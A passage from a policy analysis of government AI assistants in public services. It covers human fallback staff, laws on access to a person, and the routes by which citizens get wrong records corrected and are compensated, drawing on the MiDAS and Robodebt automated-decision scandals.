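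Fallback staff have an advantage over these reviewers because a citizen tells them what went wrong, whereas a judge looking at a risk score has no one to point out that the software dropped a field. The citizen's explanation should make factual errors, like a missing flat number, fairly easy to correct. It helps less when the assistant has made a judgement, such as whether a grandmother's account of an absent father is adequate, because the employee may assume the software's assessment is neutral.

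Employees with heavy workloads are more likely to defer to the assistant. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An employee with six minutes per call can accept the assistant's version in one minute, but checking it takes the other five and perhaps more.

Green would require agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit that evidence to public review. A department could gather some of it cheaply by adding test transactions to the fallback team's work, some with known errors and others that are correct but wrongly disputed by a citizen, and counting how often staff reach the right result. It could also vary whether staff read the citizen's account before or after the assistant's summary. If accuracy fell when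 the summary came first, the department could show the citizen's account first.

### Laws on access to a person

California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, is the most detailed new law, but it doesn't bind public bodies. From 1 January 2027, companies it covers must offer a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that, after a request, companies must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give them an appointment time within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones.

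Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) notes that the law covers only a "large private business", defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee justified the bill by citing "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, and the harm it does in urgent matters such as legal rights, debts and healthcare. Benefits are similarly urgent, but the law does not help a Californian stuck in a state benefit office's chatbot. New York City proposed a rule in October that would require a single button or command for reaching a person, but it also applies to businesses.

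During the debate on the Californian bill, CalChamber (2026), a business lobby, asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute requirement, or only one qualified to resolve the issue. The answer matters because if any representative will do, a company can comply by hiring people to repeat what the screen shows. According to PYMNTS, CalChamber also argued that a fixed time limit would push staff to end calls faster. That is a fair objection to measuring only how quickly callers reach a person, and a reason to also measure whether their problems are corrected.

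Under section 6a of Finland's law on digital services (published in Finlex, the official legal database), an authority may use an automated chat service to advise people only if users know they are talking to a machine and can contact a human at the authority. The authority must also make sure in advance that the advice is correct, which is much harder with a language model than with scripted replies.

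The Finnish government has drafted an amendment to accommodate AI-based chatbots. According to an April 2026 comment on Hankeikkuna (2026), the government's project register, the draft doesn't make clear which kinds of automation the existing section covers. The section also applies only to advice that doesn't result in an official decision, so it wouldn't guarantee access to a person for someone whose transaction had gone wrong. The European and British rights to human intervention, by contrast, apply only when there has been a significant automated decision. Both kinds of rule could therefore fail to cover an assistant that records an address wrongly.

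### The case for fewer staff

The main argument for cutting staff is that the assistant does most of their work. If employees used to spend ten minutes on each of 100,000 transactions a month, they spent about 16,700 hours. Spending 490 hours on repairs instead saves most of that time, and it still would if the error rate were several times higher. The money saved could also improve the service. Brian Peltier, SSA's chief AI officer, argues in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* that when people who are comfortable online use digital services, the agency can devote more staff to those who need help in person.

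Many assistants, however, will replace a web form rather than a clerk. Suppose one in 20 users of an existing form phones for help, and each call takes ten minutes. Staff then spend about 830 hours on calls per 100,000 transactions. If the assistant eliminates all those calls but staff spend 490 hours repairing its errors, the department saves about 340 hours. If the confirmation screen can reveal only early errors, repairs take about 850 hours and the department saves no time. The case for cutting staff therefore depends on what the assistant replaces and on errors staying rare. No government has published an error rate for completed transactions.

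These sums also leave out the citizen's time. A department saves money whenever someone with a wrong record gives up, because it never has to correct the record. If 1,170 people with wrong records each spend an hour trying to get help before giving up, they lose more than twice as many hours as the repair team works.

Staff cuts are also slow to reverse. SSA had about 57,000 employees before its recent reductions and 48,530 by the end of September 2026, and it met phone demand partly by borrowing staff from its field offices. A department can't fill a gap this way if it has dismissed the people who understood its registers. A faulty update can multiply the error rate in a day, while a new employee may need months of training before she can safely change a record. The safest order is to launch the assistant, measure its errors across at least one busy season, and reduce staff only as the measured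 workload falls.

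## Reversal, appeal and compensation

An employee can put "Flat 3" back in a register in a minute, but by then the wrong address may already have cost the tenant money. Suppose the assistant also sent the wrong address to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays him £100 a week in Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability. The DWP posts him a review form, which ends up with the court letter in the hallway of 41 Station Road, and he doesn't return it. The DWP can end an award if someone fails to return the form without good reason, so it ends his and posts the decision to the same incomplete address.

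A person might discover an AI assistant's mistake when a payment doesn't arrive. In Britain, they can seek a remedy in at least six ways, and may need several because each repairs only part of the damage.

### Six routes to a remedy

| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction on request | The claimant or his representative | None for the address | Change the address; reverse a decision at any time for an "official error" | Force staff to act |
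| Rectification under data protection law | Anyone whose personal data is wrong | None for him; the body normally has a month to respond | Correct the record and alert others who received it | Restore the benefit |
| Internal review ("mandatory reconsideration") | The claimant | One month from the decision, or up to 13 months with good reason | Replace the decision and pay arrears | Award compensation |
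| Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal | A claimant who has asked for a reconsideration | One month from the result, or up to 12 months more with permission | Replace the decision with one that binds the DWP | Award compensation or have the software repaired |
| Complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) | Anyone who suffered injustice, through an MP | Normally 12 months from learning of the problem | Recommend an apology, a payment or a change of practice | Compel the department or change the decision |
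| Judicial review (England and Wales) | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Promptly, and within three months | Cancel the decision and order a new one | Usually, award damages for poor administration |

Asking for a correction is the quickest route. If an employee with the right powers accepts that the form never reached him, she can reverse the decision and pay the arrears without a formal dispute.

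If she refuses, he has a month to request a reconsideration, generally counted from the day the DWP posts its decision to the last address it holds. The department pays PIP every four weeks, so he may have only a few days left when he notices that the money has stopped. He can ask for more time, and the Upper Tribunal held in 2017 that a claimant can still appeal if the DWP turns down a late request. He has to make the late request within 13 months.

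The power to reverse an official error has no deadline, so it matters most to people who discover the problem late. But the regulations define an official error as one made by an officer of the DWP or the tax authority that nobody outside those departments caused or materially contributed to. GDS and the tenant who pressed "confirm" are both outside those departments, so on a strict reading, a mistake by a shared government assistant might not count as an official error. Ministers should amend the definition before any assistant starts updating benefit records.

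Rectification is the only one of the six routes designed to deal with copies of the wrong address held elsewhere. Under Article 19 of the UK's data protection regulation, a body that corrects personal data must tell everyone it gave the old version to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The tenant can also ask the body who those recipients are. Australia's Privacy Act and the US Privacy Act contain similar rights to have federal records corrected, though the US right covers only citizens and permanent residents. None of these laws restores a benefit, so he should request a reconsideration at the same time.

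The tribunal would probably be sympathetic, since someone who never received a form has a good reason for not returning it. But it examines his entitlement, not how the department treated him. Judges normally expect people to appeal before seeking judicial review, so judicial review is more useful where there is nothing to appeal against, for example if the DWP doesn't answer him. English courts have also generally refused to let claimants sue for negligence over benefit decisions.

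Australia and the United States have similar appeal stages but different deadlines. Americans usually have 60 days to challenge a Social Security decision at each stage. In Australia, lateness mainly affects back pay. Someone who asks for a review more than 13 weeks after the notice generally gets the money only from the date of the request. An Australian in the tenant's position could therefore lose several months of payments even after winning.

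### What a full reversal has to trace

The incomplete address has led to letters, decisions and missed payments, and correcting it does not undo any of them. Canada's principle of recoverability would let staff return the assistant to a safe state, but most of the damage is now in other systems.

| What followed the wrong address | What a reversal requires |
|---|---|
| Copies in other registers | Correct each one and confirm the result |
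| Letters posted to it | Send them again with new deadlines |
| Decisions based on his silence | Reconsider each as if he had not missed the deadline |
| Payments stopped, reduced or taken | Pay the arrears and return any deductions |
| Other people's benefits | Check everyone whose entitlement depends on his |
| Overdraft charges and late rent | Compensate him |
| Notes that he failed to cooperate | Remove them, so that they don't count against him later |

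The DWP could easily overlook other people affected by the mistake. Suppose the tenant's sister looks after him and receives Carer's Allowance, worth more than £80 a week. She qualifies only because he receives PIP, so her payments stop when his do. She may then have to make a new claim, with its own deadline, even though there was no mistake in her case. If the department looks only at the tenant's file, it will consider the case closed while she is still without her allowance.

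A correction can also destroy the evidence needed for the rest of the reversal. If the corrected address overwrites the wrong one, staff can no longer tell which letters were sent to the wrong place. The register should keep the wrong entry, mark it as wrong, and record the dates it was in force.

Meanwhile, the tenant has to pay his rent without PIP, which doesn't continue during a reconsideration or an appeal. The United States has a better rule for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. Recipients who challenge a cut within ten days of receiving the notice can normally keep their payments until the agency has reconsidered, though they may have to repay the money if they lose. Someone whose notice went to the wrong address could easily miss that deadline.

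A simple calculation supports paying people while their cases are reconsidered. Suppose 100 people lose a benefit of £100 a week after an address error, all of them say they never received the form, and 90 are right. Reconsideration takes ten weeks. Paying everyone costs £100,000, of which £10,000 goes to people who weren't entitled to it, and the department can recover some of that later. Paying nobody leaves the other 90 people without a total of £90,000 while they wait, and some will miss rent payments. The case for paying is stronger when the department's own log shows that the address changed just before the letter went out.

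### Compensation for poor administration

Winning the appeal gets the tenant his arrears. After 14 weeks without PIP, that is £1,400, but he also has £90 in overdraft charges and has spent many hours on the phone. For those he needs a special payment, which the department makes voluntarily. DWP's *Financial redress for maladministration* (2012), a staff guide last updated in July 2025, sets out three kinds:

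- payment for a benefit that someone lost because of the department's mistake;
- payment for actual losses or costs, such as the overdraft charges;
- a consolatory payment for injustice or hardship, usually between £50 and £500.

A remedy is meant to return the person to the position they would have been in without the mistake, in line with the PHSO's *Principles for Remedy*. The department can pay extra for a long delay, but it rarely covers the cost of a lawyer. Under the principles, public bodies should also acknowledge mistakes quickly, apologise, explain their decisions on remedies, learn from complaints and consider other people harmed by the same fault.

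Staff should consider a special payment even if nobody asks for one, but few people get one. A ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament gives a figure of 9,585 payments, worth £1.20 million, in 2021–22 for a department with 22 million customers. That is about one payment for every 2,300 customers, at an average of £125.

Two features of the scheme would cause problems for users of a government assistant. It covers maladministration by the DWP, which could argue that its staff acted properly on the address they had. Officers must also consider whether the customer's own actions contributed to the hardship, and they may count the tenant's tap on "confirm" as such an action. He has no right of appeal if they refuse. He can complain to the department, then to the Independent Case Examiner, a free service that the DWP provides, and finally to the PHSO through his MP.

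The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) can get people more compensation than the Department for Work and Pensions usually pays. HM Revenue and Customs, for example, paid a disabled man £1,500 after taking over a year to refer his case to the board that could approve his grants, according to the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Ombudsman warns public services’ communications are falling short for people with disabilities*. Public bodies comply with 99% of the PHSO's recommendations, according to a hearing summary by Beyond the Vote, a website that covers Parliament.

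A high compliance rate can hide refusals in the most expensive cases, because it counts a £200 payment to one person the same as a remedy for a generation. For example, the PHSO found maladministration in how the DWP told women about changes to their state pension age. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's disappointment that the government rejected the remedy, although it accepted the finding and apologised.

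Australia's equivalent of special payments is the Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration. It lets federal agencies compensate people to whom they owe no legal duty to pay. Defective administration includes unreasonably failing to follow procedures or to have any, and giving incorrect or ambiguous advice. The last category could cover someone misled by a chatbot, if the agency accepts the chatbot's answers as its own advice. The scheme has no fixed ceiling, but it generally doesn't pay for distress alone. Payment is discretionary, and people who are refused can complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can only recommend a different result. The US federal government has no general scheme of this kind.

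The most relevant ombudsman findings from 2025 concern an older kind of automation than chatbots. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss interviews or fail to meet other requirements. A 2022 law required an official to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the computer system kept cancelling them automatically. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that 964 people were affected. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson found the cancellations unlawful in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in August 2025.

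The employment department had draft legal advice about the problem in March 2024, months before the cancellations stopped. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's conclusion that the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers "rather than assuming the risk for itself". Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites an estimate that the same system also put about 310,000 people at risk of cancellation by miscounting a deadline. The law gave them 28 days to reconnect with an employment provider from the day they first learned of a missed contact, but the system counted from the missed contact itself. The tenant has a similar problem with his one-month deadline.

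The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened this investigation without waiting for a complaint. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman has no such power, so a fault in a British assistant could affect thousands of people before one of them persuaded an MP to refer a complaint.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two earlier automated systems show what happens when these routes must handle tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Both applied fixed rules, not a language model, to income records and demanded money from people who had received benefits.

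Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), used in the *Cahoo* case, automatically determined that people had committed unemployment fraud. The state took money from their wages and tax refunds. The Michigan Supreme Court described two of the system's victims in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund before resolving the appeal. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency also took his refunds and at first rejected his appeal as late. It eventually decided both cases in the men's favour and returned the money.

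The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full review, reported in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
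|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to commit fraud. The rate therefore measures false accusations of fraud, not mistaken findings of overpayment. The second row also suggests that human review may not prevent false accusations, since the agency withdrew almost half of the findings that an investigator had handled.

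Bauserman sued in September 2015. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from when the state first took a person's money, not from when it made its decision. That saved his claim but excluded everyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015, six months before he filed. In 2022, the court held 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, because the law on unemployment benefits gave them no adequate remedy. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test, under which she thought the plaintiffs had no right to damages.

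The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement. People had to file a claim form by 14 April 2023. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the system had wrongly accused shared the money.

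Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated debts by spreading annual income evenly across the year, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people, with 794,000 debts, for almost the same amount of money. The method was bound to fail because fewer than one in ten recipients had a steady income, according to the department's own data.

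A royal commission reported on Robodebt in July 2023, calling it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

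The government agreed in two stages to pay Robodebt's victims. A court approved the first settlement, of about A$112 million, in June 2021. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Of that, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. The Federal Court approved the agreement in June 2026.

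People from whom the government recovered unlawful debts can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or submit evidence for an individual assessment, which could pay much more. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt notice harmed them. The court expects the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### Why individual wins changed so little

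Few people appealed in either Michigan or Australia. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. If the state had relied on appeals alone, roughly 44,000 wrong findings would have stood. In Australia, Robodebt's online system went national in September 2016. By the end of February 2017, only 106 people had applied to the tribunal about it that financial year, according to a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database.

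Both systems also left people to disprove what the computer had inferred. The Michigan plaintiffs alleged that the agency's questionnaires didn't explain why it suspected them. In Australia, officials had previously checked the strongest cases themselves, often by asking employers for information. Under Robodebt, they gave people an income figure and left them to contradict it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), many couldn't because the debts often went back to 2010, and their old employers had closed or wouldn't help them find payslips.

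Both systems made the mistake of averaging people's earnings. In one group of Michigan findings that the state overturned, 72% involved quarterly wages that the agency had averaged, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Australians who reached the tribunal often won. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. But the first level of the tribunal sat in private and didn't publish its decisions, so a successful appeal removed one person's debt without changing anyone else's.

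In the clearest example, Terry Carney, then a part-time tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing, but it sent only written submissions, which didn't address whether averaging was lawful. The department neither appealed nor told the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. In May 2018, it received internal advice not to challenge another loss because doing so would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

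Australia has since changed the law to make this harder. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. It can make an agency attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can issue guidance decisions that other members must consider. Kyrou, a judge, believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt no later than March 2017. That seems plausible for a scheme that generates hundreds of rulings. The rules are less likely to work where an agency concedes every case before the hearing, because the tribunal then has little to publish.

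Britain's First-tier Tribunal doesn't generally publish its benefit decisions. If 50 tenants won separate appeals over missing flat numbers, the connection might go unnoticed outside the Department for Work and Pensions.

MiDAS and Robodebt differ from a conversational assistant in ways that make their error rates a poor guide to how often an assistant will be wrong. Agencies used both systems to recover money by accusing people who had asked for nothing, whereas an assistant mostly responds to requests and has no savings target to meet. Robodebt also lasted as long as it did because officials kept using a method they had reason to think unlawful, which better software wouldn't have prevented.

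An agency could also find it harder to identify the people affected by an assistant's mistakes than those affected by Robodebt, which would make the mistakes harder to correct. Robodebt applied one formula to everyone and recorded each debt. An assistant might leave the flat number out of an address in one conversation and keep it in the next, and if it wrongly discourages someone from claiming a benefit, no official file records the loss.

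### Complaints or automatic correction

An agency that discovers a fault can wait for people to complain, or it can search for everyone affected and correct their cases itself. Michigan did both, but a search was the only way to reach most of the victims. By August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million as a result of its own review, and nobody had to appeal to be included. About six and a half years later, the lawsuit produced a similar sum for a far smaller group. The review returned money the state had taken, while the settlement also compensated people for hardship.

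The Robodebt settlement is less generous. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people who didn't register by 6 March 2026 would receive nothing, although the court later accepted those who registered by mid-May. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, 29% of the 433,000 people in the court's total. The government holds the data that determines which payment each person can get, and any compensation left over goes back to it.

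For an assistant, the difference between waiting for complaints and searching for errors could be just as large. Suppose a badly described field has removed the flat numbers of 2,000 tenants from a register. If 7% of them complain, as in Michigan, the department repairs 140 records. If it instead searches for conversations in which someone gave a flat number and the register now has none, and this finds 90% of the cases, it repairs 1,800. The department has to run the search before it deletes the conversations, and it needs a lawful way to link them to the people who had them.

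Automatic correction can introduce new errors, for instance if someone had mentioned a friend's flat or has moved again since. A department can avoid most of these by asking each person to confirm the new address, and can lift any penalty for missed letters straight away. The search also costs money, although reviewing 2,000 similar cases together should be much cheaper than hearing even a few hundred separate appeals.

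A more serious drawback is that a mass correction can become a reason to refuse compensation. When the DWP moved people from older incapacity benefits to Employment and Support Allowance, it underpaid some of them. It later searched for those affected and paid their arrears, but it ruled out special payments for the whole group. According to PHSO's *An investigation into DWP's handling of migration to Employment and Support Allowance*, the department's reasons included the extra cost, the precedent for future exercises, and its argument that special payments were for individuals, not large corrections. The PHSO found that the DWP chose the remedy without knowing what injustice people had suffered, which was inconsistent with the *Principles for Remedy*.

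The PHSO was right, because people owed the same arrears can suffer very different harm. One person who goes 14 weeks without £100 may use savings, while another may lose a home. The department should therefore use both methods, first automatically correcting the record, paying what it owes and restarting every missed deadline, then inviting people to claim for any further loss. The Robodebt settlement, which offered a choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, is a reasonable model for the second stage, as long as people get the basic payment without having to register.

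Automatic correction should work only in the person's favour. A search for missing flat numbers may also find people who were overpaid, perhaps because a letter asking about their income never reached them. An official should examine each of those cases and hear from the person before the department demands any money. The department should not start recovering a debt while the person disputes it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended such a pause for Australia's benefits agency, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue.
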